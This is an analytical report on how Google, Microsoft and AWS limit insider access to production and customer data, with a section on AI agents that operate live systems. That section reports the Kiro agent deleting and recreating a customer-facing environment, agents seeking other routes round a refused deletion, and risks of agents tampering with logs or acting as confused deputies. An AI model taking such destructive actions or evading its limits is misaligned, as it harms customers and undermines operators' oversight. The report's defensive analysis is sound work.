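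Beekley and Bird's team checks its own uses of break-glass access. After each use, a group that works across Google's products also contacts the team to ask whether there was a good reason.

### Drills and panic rooms

Emergency routes need regular testing because people forget how to use them and the routes can break. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for production test them, and Beekley and Bird's team practices its own procedure regularly.

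Drills create a small security problem, since reviewers who see many harmless uses may start to assume that every use is harmless. A dishonest engineer could also claim that a real use was a drill. A company could avoid this by telling its security team about each drill in advance and treating any unannounced use as real.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend restricting who can break the glass, generally to SREs, and sometimes where they can do it. A company that normally ignores network location when deciding whom to trust can make an exception for a few "panic rooms" with extra physical security. A remote attacker with an engineer's stolen password would then also have to enter the building or persuade someone inside to help. A dishonest SRE with permission to enter could still get in, but colleagues might ask what they were doing there.

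### How Norwegian hospitals came to rely on exceptions

Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass access can become routine if a company doesn't take audits seriously. There is little public evidence on how often this happens at cloud providers, but researchers have studied it in hospitals.

Hospital staff need access to patients' records at short notice, and the people who write the access rules can't always predict which records will be needed. A patient may change wards, or a doctor may ask a specialist in another department for advice. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that let staff override the normal rules. It found that too many staff used the overrides, and used them too often, for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was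 so large and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative.

A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. About 45% of users had authorized themselves to open records, and they had opened the records of roughly half of 100,000 patients this way.

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) summarizes Rostad's later research on eight hospitals in central Norway, which gives more precise figures. Staff at these hospitals could override the normal rules through either a general exception, meant for legitimate work that the rules hadn't anticipated, or a separate route for real emergencies. In one month, they used the general exception 54,096 times, which made up 17% of all the times they opened a record, and the emergency route only 67 times.

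The emergency route therefore stayed rare, but perhaps only because staff had an easier way around the rules. At another hospital, Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the general exception did not consciously choose a reason when prompted. Researchers there also interviewed 17 frequent users, of whom about half found the procedure irritating and the others said that people get used to it.

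Hospitals then did little with the logs. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, covers four hospital trusts. None systematically checked its logs for snooping on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mainly at patients' request. The software accepted any word or character as a reason for opening a record. Riksrevisjonen concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

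At one of the trusts, when one employee used the general exception, other staff could also open the patient's record for 24 hours without giving a reason. A cloud provider could make a similar mistake if it relaxed the rules for a whole team in response to one engineer's emergency.

Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted to having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. In the same survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read, because the log would show it. Engineers could similarly hesitate to use break-glass access if reviewers treat every use as suspicious, which may prolong an outage.

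### Reviewing more events than people can read

Software can make large logs easier to review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital system recorded more than 4 million accesses in a week. It proposes using software to look for a legitimate explanation for each access, so that people need to examine only the unexplained ones. Google's structured justifications already partly serve this purpose.

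Oslo University Hospital tried a different method in a pilot project that ended in 2012. Its software searched about 7.3 million record accesses for eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 accesses an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 of those to department managers for follow-up. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't measure how much snooping the software missed.

### Why a cloud provider may do better

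A cloud provider should find it easier than a hospital to keep emergency access rare. A patient could die if a doctor is refused access to a record. Hystad writes that hospitals therefore allow access when in doubt, whereas the operators of most other critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, refuse it. In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad likewise accepts that access to information comes before privacy in a medical crisis.

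Much of a cloud engineer's work is also more repetitive than a doctor's. If engineers keep needing emergency access for the same repair, the provider can build a tool for it. Rostad and Edsberg hoped hospitals would similarly use their logs to adjust the normal rules and reduce the need for exceptions. Google can also review each emergency if there are only a few, which a hospital with thousands of exceptions a month can't do by hand.

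The difference is smaller during an outage. Google says its first priority then is to restore service as quickly as possible, which is closer to a hospital's priorities than to a nuclear plant's. Beekley described his team's use of break-glass access as "incredibly rare" but gave no number, and Google doesn't seem to have published a company-wide figure. A yearly count of emergency uses, along with the share that reviewers found unjustified, would let customers check that description.

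## How Microsoft and AWS limit their own engineers

Microsoft and AWS also restrict what their engineers can do in production, but they publish less about it than Google does. Microsoft explains in some detail how an engineer gets temporary access to Microsoft 365, its email and office software. AWS describes its controls only in general terms, except for one service whose documentation explains exactly how several operators must agree before a command runs.

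### Zero standing access at Microsoft 365

Software does most of the routine work in Microsoft 365. Under the service's rule of zero standing access, engineers must request privileged access to production systems or customers' data each time they need it. Microsoft bases the rule on the assumption that everyone is a potential threat to the service.

The "zero" covers only privileged access. By default, engineers can read some general information about systems for troubleshooting. Without approval, an engineer might be able to see that a mail server was running slowly, but not open a mailbox on it.

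To work on the service, an engineer needs a special account, which requires pre-employment screening, a background check, training and a manager's approval. Microsoft repeats the background check every two years and the training every year, and its software disables the account if either lapses. When engineers change teams, their eligibility expires on a set date unless the new manager agrees to extend it. Microsoft disables a departing employee's account on their last day and can act urgently when it dismisses someone.

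Engineers can't use the account to request privileged access until they join a role that matches their job, which takes another request and another approval from a manager. Members of these roles are much like the eligible members under Google's access on demand.

### A Lockbox request from start to finish

Engineers ask for access through a system called Lockbox. Suppose the customer whose mailbox searches return nothing uses Microsoft 365. An engineer asks Lockbox for access to the system that holds the mailbox, for a stated time and reason. According to Microsoft, the request must meet six criteria:

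- The engineer is eligible for a service account.
- The engineer belongs to the Lockbox role for this kind of work.
- The requested time is within the permitted maximum.
- There is a legitimate business reason.
- The system is within the scope of the engineer's work.
- A manager approves.

Software can check most of these. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* explains that Lockbox automatically rejects requests that fall outside an engineer's roles or exceed the permitted limits. Approvers therefore never see those requests, and mainly have to judge whether the reason for a request is good enough.

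A manager can easily refuse a junior engineer, so asking a manager for approval avoids the pressure to approve that Barrett and colleagues warned about. But the manager may know less about the system than a teammate would, and may be just as keen to end an outage. Microsoft also bars engineers from holding roles that together would let them approve their own actions. None of the six criteria covers whether the person entering the commands understands them, and a lack of such understanding was the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts.

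Once the manager approves, the engineer can work in one of two ways. The first is Remote PowerShell, a tool for sending typed commands to a server. The level of access Lockbox granted determines which commands the engineer can run. In Exchange Online, the email part of Microsoft 365, an engineer might be able to run `Get-Mailbox`, which looks up a mailbox's settings, but not `Set-Mailbox`, which changes them.

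A Lockbox approval gives an engineer less access than a whole production role at Google would, but more than approval of one exact command. Microsoft says Lockbox grants access for the specific action requested, but in practice the engineer seems to get a set of commands, some of which may have nothing to do with the broken search index. The harm the engineer could do with them depends on how narrowly the request defines the system. If the request names a server that holds many customers' mailboxes, the engineer might be able to reach the wrong mailbox.

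The second way is Remote Desktop, which shows the server's screen on the engineer's computer. Engineers can use it only from a secure admin workstation, a laptop that Microsoft has suppliers build for the purpose. The laptop has no working USB ports and no email, runs only approved programs, and allows limited web browsing. Microsoft checks these laptops periodically and automatically disables any that don't meet its current security rules.

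These restrictions protect mainly against outside attackers. An engineer who can't read email on the laptop can't open a malicious attachment there, and an attacker who steals only the engineer's password still needs the laptop. The restrictions protect less against a dishonest engineer, who already has the laptop. Disabling the USB ports makes it harder to copy a large database, but the engineer could still photograph a private message on the screen.

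The engineer's laptop connects through a gateway, which also requires a physical smart card. The gateway disconnects a session after 15 idle minutes and signs the engineer out after 24 hours. Engineers have no permissions on the gateway itself, so they shouldn't be able to turn off its checks. The gateway enforces encryption and proof of identity but doesn't examine each command, so it is not a safe proxy. Lockbox and the software policies on the servers restrict what the engineer can run.

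Lockbox withdraws access when the approved time is up. Microsoft doesn't publish the maximum length of a grant. The gateway's 24-hour limit applies to a session, and a Lockbox grant could be shorter or longer. Microsoft also doesn't say what happens if Lockbox fails, though it presumably has an emergency route.

Customers can pay for Customer Lockbox, which requires their own administrator to approve Microsoft engineers' access to their data. This is a different kind of control because Microsoft no longer makes the decision alone.

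### What Microsoft's progress reports measure

Microsoft also publishes progress reports on the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program that it announced in November 2023. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes a new system that looks for persistent access to production resources. The system removes such access automatically where it can and otherwise starts an investigation.

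Microsoft probably built this system because some people at the company had standing access. That doesn't contradict its policy for Microsoft 365, because the initiative covers the whole company and the standing access may have been elsewhere. But it is a good reason to treat "zero" as a rule that somebody has to enforce. Microsoft did not report how much standing access the system found.

The table combines the 2024 figures with those from Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report and from *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of its July 2026 report.

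| Measure | September 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-down devices | More than 15,000 new ones in three months | Required for all production access | No figure |
| Just-in-time access to engineering systems | Permanent access removed for two types of administrator | Standing access "reduced" and temporary elevation required | No figure |
| Login methods that resist phishing | Complete in production | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
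| Credentials isolated so that they can't be used across security boundaries | Controls on more than 110,000 certificate registrations | About 98%, up from about 94% in April | 98.7% |

The most precise figures concern stolen passwords and credentials. Customers can learn little from them about the risk from dishonest employees, who can log in with their own credentials. To judge that risk, it would be more useful to know how many Lockbox requests engineers make, how many of those requests managers refuse, and how much standing access remains.

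The more relevant rule, on locked-down devices, is one of the clearest differences between Microsoft and Google. Google switched from second computers to secured phones, but Microsoft still distributes extra computers on a large scale. Microsoft's method tries to keep attackers off the computer that sends the command, whereas Google's is meant to work even if an attacker already controls it.

Microsoft has also worked to secure its software supply chain, which could otherwise give engineers a way around Lockbox. By November 2025, nearly all changes to its production code went through a check that a person was present, and its code repositories required a minimum number of approvers. A program to reduce the powers of Microsoft's own applications was 78% complete.

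In its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft counted three objectives that had reached their target, three that were close and twelve with significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If the total is still about 28, around ten are in none of these groups. Microsoft warned in 2024 that it would never reach 100% on many of its standards, because the amount of work keeps changing.

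### AWS's general account

AWS relies heavily on automation and on narrow interfaces for its operators, which resemble Google's safe proxies. AWS writes that these interfaces permit only limited operations that don't disclose customer data, and that they require approval from more than one person for sensitive operations. Operators need an up-to-date workstation and a physical security token, and receive short-lived credentials. AWS puts employees in permission groups, which it updates automatically when someone changes jobs or leaves.

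AWS is more specific about monitoring. A program on each machine quickly copies the log of operators' actions to a central system run by the AWS security team. If the program stops for any reason, the security team gets an alert. Erasing the machine's own log would therefore not be enough to hide an action. AWS also monitors the network separately, and it bans shared accounts so that it can trace every action to a particular person. The operators' managers and the security organization receive regular summaries of unusual activity.

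Different teams run the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it, which is a form of separation of duties. An engineer on the access team might be able to grant themselves extra powers but could not also switch off the monitoring, while one on the monitoring team could perhaps interfere with the logs but would have no special access to hide. AWS goes further and writes that "no individual or group" could subvert its important controls. This is a bold claim because two-person rules generally fail if enough people collude, and AWS doesn't explain how it would stop a group with members on both teams.

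AWS says its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in some services, including EC2 virtual machines. When staff need to reach internal resources that may hold customer data, for example to fix a fault, AWS says it applies "an additional layer of control to restrict, evaluate, and monitor operator access". Some of its services must therefore still allow such access.

AWS doesn't describe this additional layer or define a "sensitive" operation, so customers can't tell whether the command that took down S3 in 2017 would now need a second person's approval. AWS also doesn't specify who can approve, how many people must agree, whether they see the exact command, or how soon credentials expire.

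AWS lists "contingent authorization" among its security measures but doesn't define it. Read plainly, the term means that permission depends on some condition, which might be an open support ticket or a colleague's agreement. AWS lists multi-party approval separately, so it probably means something else by the term. It uses similar language to describe a system that makes certain permissions depend on cryptographic proof of the customer's authorization, but it doesn't connect that system to the term.

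AWS writes that operators cannot bypass its monitoring, but it doesn't describe how emergency access works. Its engineers must have had fairly broad powers, or a quick way to get them, when they improvised a recovery during the DynamoDB outage of October 2025. AWS doesn't say whether they already had those powers or had to request them, or who had to approve.

### The operator quorum in AWS KMS

AWS is much more specific about its Key Management Service (KMS), which stores and uses customers' encryption keys. Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that do the encryption themselves, protect the keys. AWS says that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export the keys in readable form, even during a disaster.

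Operators still have to manage the devices, and a dishonest one might try to weaken the devices' protections. AWS therefore requires a quorum, a minimum number of operators who must agree to a command. Each operator signs commands with a private key held on a hardware token, which AWS also uses to authenticate the operator's actions. The devices store the matching public keys and the operators' roles, along with rules for each command.

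AWS's *Internal communication security* gives the example of a command called Foo that needs two members of a role called Bar. The process works as follows:

1. One operator creates the command and signs it.
2. A second operator signs the same command.
3. An operator sends the command and both signatures to the hardware device.
4. The device looks up each signer's public key in its own list and uses it to verify the signature.
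5. The device checks whether the signers satisfy a rule for Foo, and runs the command only if they do.

The device rejects a command that only one member of Bar has signed. A second signature from the same member shouldn't help, because the rule depends on which people signed. Changing the command after the first signature shouldn't help either, because that signature would no longer match.

This is stricter than the approval of a typical command through Google's Tool Proxy. There, a program checks that somebody has approved the command before running it, so an attacker who took over that program might be able to skip the check. In KMS, the device that carries out the command verifies the approvals itself, so an attacker who controlled every computer between the operators and the device would still need signatures from two tokens.

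The design also guards against tampering with group lists, the weakness Doyensec pointed out in safe proxies. KMS keeps its list of operators and the rules in the system's protected state. AWS says no single operator can modify the critical protections, so adding a false operator presumably needs a quorum too.

Campagna, Cohen and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that the protocol for managing these groups of devices and operators is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is far stronger evidence than a company's general description of its controls, but the proof covers only the protocol, so it can't rule out two operators agreeing to misuse their tokens.

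A compromised workstation might also be a problem. If an operator reads a command there before signing it with the token, malicious software could display a harmless command and send the token a different one to sign. Google's secured phones address this by showing the command on a second device. AWS's description of the quorum doesn't cover what operators see when they sign.

The quorum applies to commands that operators send to the devices. Ordinary encryption and decryption requests come from AWS's servers over a separate secure connection, and no operators sign them. If an engineer could make a service send a valid decryption request, the quorum would not stop it. AWS uses made-up names in its example and doesn't say how many signatures real commands need.

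### The goal of cutting access by 80%

In 2016, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, told a conference in London that he wanted an 80% cut in staff access to data, even though the business was doubling. His reasons, according to ITPro's *AWS eliminates human interactions with its customers' data*, were that people make mistakes and attackers steal their credentials. AWS had spent that year automating many manual procedures.

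It is unclear whether Schmidt's 80% referred to the number of employees with access, the number of times they used it, or something else. It is also unclear whether he meant total access or access relative to the size of the business. With the business doubling, an 80% cut in total access would be a 90% cut relative to size, while an 80% cut relative to size would be only a 60% cut in total access.

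AWS does not seem to have published how far access fell. After its annual conference in 2017, it wrote that all its service teams had specific goals for removing human access to systems and data, but it gave no figures. Schmidt discussed the 80% target again at a security conference in Boston in 2019. G5 Cyber Security's *AWS CISO Talks Risk Reduction, Development, Recruitment*, a short summary of an article about his remarks, reports that reducing access led to more automation, which freed staff for projects they cared about and helped AWS recruit and keep them.

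### Comparing the three providers

| | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Another authorized person, often a teammate | A manager | More than one person for sensitive operations, otherwise unspecified |
| What they approve | One command, or temporary membership in a role | Temporary access to a system, with restricted commands | "Sensitive operations", which AWS doesn't define |
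| How long access lasts | One command, or typically less than a day for a role | Up to an unpublished maximum | Unspecified, though credentials are "short-lived" |
| Which services it covers | Foundational services and some others under the strictest settings | Microsoft 365, with similar controls for Azure and Dynamics 365 | AWS in general, with stricter designs for some services |
| What is public | Designs, an example policy and some emergency routes | Criteria for requests, session limits and progress figures | A general description, and the KMS quorum in detail |

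Some of these differences are in the controls themselves. Microsoft has a manager approve requests where Google often has a teammate do it, and it gives engineers special laptops where Google uses secured phones. The AWS KMS quorum checks approvals in hardware, and neither Google nor Microsoft describes anything similar for routine approvals.

Other apparent differences may only reflect what the companies publish. AWS doesn't say whether its approvers see every command in full, as Google's do when they use a safe proxy, or whether its credentials expire sooner than a Google role grant, so its controls could be more or less strict than Google's. Similarly, Google looks more permissive about emergency access partly because it admits that one person can sometimes act alone, but Microsoft and AWS probably have exceptions too.

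Google has published the most about its controls, so outsiders can find specific weaknesses in them, such as BAB's emergency flag or the policies that allow unreviewed code. They can't do the same for a control that AWS describes only as "contingent authorization". A provider that discloses more isn't necessarily safer, though. Google, for example, deleted UniSuper's private cloud.

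## AI agents that operate production systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose steps toward a goal and software tools to carry them out. Google and Amazon now use agents to write code, investigate faults and make some changes to live systems. Under the zero-touch rule, such changes should come from automation or pass a software check. Google trusts ordinary automation because engineers have reviewed its code and can predict what it will do. Engineers can also review an agent's code, but that code doesn't contain the agent's decisions.

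When a customer's mailbox searches return nothing, an ordinary repair script always deletes the search index and then starts a rebuild. An agent told to get search working might do the same, or it might restore the mailbox from a backup, or delete the mailbox and create a new one. BAB could confirm that the agent's program came from reviewed source code, but it would do so before the agent chose a repair.

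### Automation, person or extension of the engineer

If an agent counts as automation, it gets narrow permissions, safety checks and rate limits, and it doesn't need a person's approval for each action. These controls work on agents because they apply to the proposed action, regardless of the reasoning behind it. But they have to cover more possibilities than they would for a script, which can go wrong only within its few steps. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

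If an agent is treated as a person, it gets its own account, requests access for a stated reason and waits for a colleague to approve. These controls suit an agent because its behavior is unpredictable. But audits and logs protect against people partly by deterring them, and the threat of losing a job doesn't deter an agent. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made this point in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

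A company can also let an agent act with the permissions of the engineer who started it, an arrangement AWS describes in its technical guidance. This is easy to set up and prevents the agent from doing anything the engineer couldn't. However, engineers often have more access than a task needs, and their employer trusts them not to misuse it. If the agent also uses the engineer's account, the log may not show whether the engineer or the agent chose a command.

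### The Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that AWS also sells, make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours.

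The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. A second outage had involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

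Amazon publicly blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon said that no customers had inquired about the interruption, and that the same misconfigured role could have caused problems with any developer tool or with manual work. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

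Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder. Both statements could be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment in the first incident, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

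The two accounts differ more about blame than about access. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". If the newspaper is right that Kiro had the engineer's permissions, then Kiro had those unexpected permissions too. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who unexpectedly found they could delete a live system would probably have hesitated to do it.

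Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. The request goes to the engineer using Kiro, who can catch the agent's mistake, but it doesn't require a second person's approval.

After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, a form of MPA. Amazon presumably hadn't required it for all production access before, despite AWS's general statement that sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

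The protection that peer approval gives also depends on what the peer approves. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an hour and the engineer then starts an agent, the colleague may never see the command that deletes the environment. As in the UniSuper case, a safety check that blocks the deletion of an environment in use would be more reliable than peer approval.

### Separate identities for agents

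By June 2026, Amazon was giving all its agents their own identities, according to Brandwine. Its logs now record that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric", rather than that Eric did it. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes.

Brandwine described three layers of permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of powers, and a further policy narrows those powers to fit the task and the user's intent. An agent repairing a mailbox's search index might have access only to that index, even if its maximum powers covered every index in the service. A person or program has to work out the right limits for each task, and The Next Web reports that none of the layers is foolproof.

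Brandwine also gave an example much like the reported Kiro incident. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by telling the agent that the deletion would disrupt production and that it must not do that.

Such explanations can make an agent more useful, but a company can't rely on them for security. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends enforcing limits with predictable software outside the agent, because an attacker's instructions can override those from the agent's developers. It also recommends preventing agents from tampering with the logs that record their actions.

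Google has adopted similar rules. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other Google engineers, says that agents must not run with their developers' standing credentials. Each agent needs its own identity and gets access only on demand. Google also reserves some actions for humans. The paper doesn't list them, but approving a colleague's request would be an obvious candidate.

If an agent has a separate identity and can read more than the engineer using it, the engineer might use it to get data they aren't allowed to see. Malesevic and Heiser, in a companion article also titled *AI in SRE*, say that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions. An engineer who can't search the email service's logs might ask an agent that can to look for a customer's name. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its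 authority at the request of someone who has less. One solution is to check both identities and return only what the engineer may see.

According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in June 2026 that companies should build their accumulated judgment into AI systems instead of putting a human checkpoint at every step. His advice concerned company workflows in general and doesn't establish what Microsoft's own agents may do in production.

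### How an agent makes a repair at Google

Google ranks its agents' autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent manages a whole incident. At level 2, an agent can carry out a repair only after a human approves it. At level 3, it can act alone in specific, well-defined situations.

An agent called AI Operator responds to alerts at both of these levels. It needs an SRE's approval for critical operations but can deal with minor incidents itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how a repair reaches production:

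1. AI Operator receives an alert, investigates several possible causes at once and selects a repair, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines.
2. It sends the request to a gateway called Actus, which turns it into a concrete plan using a list of permitted tools.
3. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the repair relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress.
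4. If the risk looks high or production is behaving abnormally, Actus asks an SRE to approve the plan, even if the agent could normally act alone.
5. Actus carries out the plan and monitors the result. If the alert continues, AI Operator investigates again.

If AI Operator can't find the cause, it passes its notes to an engineer. SREs have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions or withdraw level 3 permissions everywhere.

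Actus is in effect a safe proxy for agents, with checks like those SRSly makes for ordinary automation. It applies the same rules to requests from people and agents. A mistaken diagnosis can still lead to an unnecessary repair, but the repair should be one that Google has judged safe under current conditions.

At level 2, the SRE who approves AI Operator's plan may be the only person involved, because an alert starts the agent. That SRE can also comment on the agent's steps and redirect its investigation, so a dishonest SRE might steer it toward a harmful repair and then approve the plan. The limited list of tools reduces this danger, but for a real two-person rule, Google would need someone other than the SRE guiding the agent to approve the plan.

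AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, though Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often it chose the wrong repair. Google doesn't plan to use agents for everything. Malesevic and Heiser write that work ordinary automation already does well can stay as it is. Wondrasek (2026) reports in *Amazon's Internal Probe* that Steve Tarcza, a director in Amazon's retail business, said his team leaves deployments to predictable systems.

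### One engineer with two agents

Code review is meant to have two people look at each change. If an engineer has one agent write a change and another review it, the same person instructs both agents. A dishonest engineer could tell the first agent to add a backdoor and the second to ignore it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues require strict isolation between the agent that writes code and any agent that tests or reviews it, so that they don't share mistaken assumptions. This should catch more errors, but it doesn't help if one person controls both agents. The reviewing agent would be harder to subvert if a separate team controlled its instructions, although that team might never read the change.

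Under SLSA's two-person rule, an agent's review does not count toward the required two people. It is less clear who counts as the author of code that an agent wrote. If the agent is the author, two people must review the change, but if the author is the engineer who gave the instructions, one other person's review is enough, even if the engineer never read the code.

TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked such code before committing it to the project's history. When the author hasn't checked the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

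Reviewers will also have more to read. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review becomes unsustainable if the volume of code grows four to ten times, and that trying to continue it leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. A reviewer who spends an hour a day on four changes would have less than four minutes for each if the number of changes quadrupled and the review time stayed the same.

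One proposal is for engineers to review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes the code. This may work well against honest mistakes in a design, but it offers little protection against an insider. A design for a faster mailbox search could be sensible even if the finished code also copies messages to the engineer's storage.

Such a shift could weaken BAB without any change to its software. If reviewers no longer read the code that engineers submit to Google's repository, BAB will still accept it, but its acceptance will be weaker evidence that anyone has checked the code.

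Emergencies may leave even less time for review. When dozens of AI-written changes arrive quickly, rolling a program back to an earlier version could remove recent security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore want AI to generate and deploy small patches during incidents instead. If someone has to approve each patch, they will have to judge new code while the service is down.

### Approving what an agent proposes

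An engineer can also ask an agent for advice and then enter the command themselves. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had linked a "trend of incidents" on its retail website partly to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been deleted from the later one.

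Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It said only one incident involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented that mistake, because the engineer acted on its advice. MPA might have prevented it if the approver had checked the advice independently. But an approver who reads the agent's confident explanation first is in much the same position as a nurse who is told the correct dose by a colleague before checking it. If neither the engineer nor the approver could have worked out the command, they can judge it no better than Microsoft's digital escorts could judge the commands they were given. A dry run helps because it shows both of them what the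 command would change.

Amazon's managers disagree about how often people should have to approve agents' actions. Tarcza said that a human must approve every change an AI makes, even publishing a document. Brandwine thinks people asked for repeated approvals review well at first, then adequately, and soon poorly. AWS recommends reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences and letting agents do more alone as their record on each type of task improves. Wondrasek adds that mandatory review requires enough qualified reviewers, and that layoffs reduce their number.

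On December 1, 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a product that lets customers set rules for their agents and prove mathematically that the agents will always follow them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as an alternative to having people review each critical decision. AWS has used similar methods on its own infrastructure for more than a decade, but Greenlight is for customers' agents and doesn't show how AWS controls its own. A proof also covers only the written rules, so an agent could still delete a live environment if no rule forbids it.

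## Can one insider still act alone? The argument, premise by premise

Google writes that BAB helps ensure that employees acting alone cannot access or affect user data, even indirectly, without proper authorization and justification. It also says that, at the strictest settings, nobody has unilateral access to its foundational services, even in an emergency, unless its staff are locked out of their own systems. The general claim is that no single insider can reach customer data or alter a protected service.

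A "single insider" here means one dishonest employee, or an outsider using one employee's account. A theft by two engineers who conspired would not disprove the claim. For the claim to be true, five premises have to hold:

- A control covers every route to the data or the service.
- No one person controls the systems that enforce the controls.
- The second person who approves a request is a real check.
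- Exceptions are few, and somebody notices each one.
- An approved action cannot hide a harmful one.

An insider needs only one of these to be false for the service they want to attack.

### Whether the controls cover every route

Google has controls on both main routes into a production service, administrative access and the software supply chain. It also protects the machines themselves, because a data center technician could otherwise bypass the proxies, the approvals and BAB by tampering with a machine directly. Google says technicians can work on a machine only if they have a valid business reason, and it hardens the machines so that someone with physical access can't easily take over the software running on them. Each machine also checks its firmware and system software when it starts up.

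Google's own wording is the best reason to doubt that coverage is complete. Google writes that the "majority" of production workloads run reviewed code, that "many" services use the latest controls, and that preventing direct human access to production is a "goal".

Google could reply that a majority of workloads may include all the important ones. For example, if 60% of jobs run reviewed code and the other 40% are experiments with no access to customer data, then every job that can read customer data is covered. This is a good reply for the software route, because Google's policy requires BAB for any service identity that can reach user data, apart from rare approved exceptions.

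The reply is weaker for administrative access, because Google doesn't state an equivalent rule. It applies the strictest access controls to foundational services and to "many" others, and names four of those others. For the rest, the controls depend on how sensitive a service is and on its "readiness" for stricter ones, so a service that holds very private data could still lack the strictest controls because it isn't ready. Google doesn't name Gmail among the services with the strictest controls, so outsiders can't tell whether an SRE on the Gmail team could still use a production role alone.

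Coverage is probably worse at companies that have copied the idea. Doyensec wrote in 2023 that these systems suffered from low adoption and lax interpretation.

### Who controls the controls

An engineer who can't get a request approved might try to change the approval service so that it no longer requires approval. Google has several defenses against this. Loosening a BAB policy takes a reviewed code change, the engineers who maintain a safe proxy have to go through a proxy themselves, and identity management gets the strictest controls because so much depends on it.

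These defenses depend on each other. The proxy relies on the identity system, whose engineers work through a proxy, and BAB checks the code of both. This circularity isn't necessarily a flaw. If every change to any of these systems needs two people, an insider acting alone can't compromise one of them to reach the others. But a failure could lock out Google as well as the insider, so Google keeps offline lockout keys that one person can use.

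A two-person rule for changes doesn't stop an engineer from exploiting a bug that already exists in the approval service, because the engineer doesn't have to change anything. The research organization RAND based its recommendations for AI companies, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), partly on interviews with 32 experts. The report says that two people must approve changes to sensitive code and that nobody should be able to bypass the rule. It lists existing vulnerabilities as one of three ways around such a rule, along with a built-in feature that forces a change through and direct access to the underlying files.

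RAND also recommends at least two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system fails the test. By this standard, safe proxies and BAB don't count as two layers, because they guard different routes. If an insider gets around the proxy and reads a mailbox directly, BAB doesn't stop them. Google has other defenses, such as monitoring and rate limits, but it doesn't claim that any of them would hold if its approval system failed completely.

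### Whether the second person is a real check

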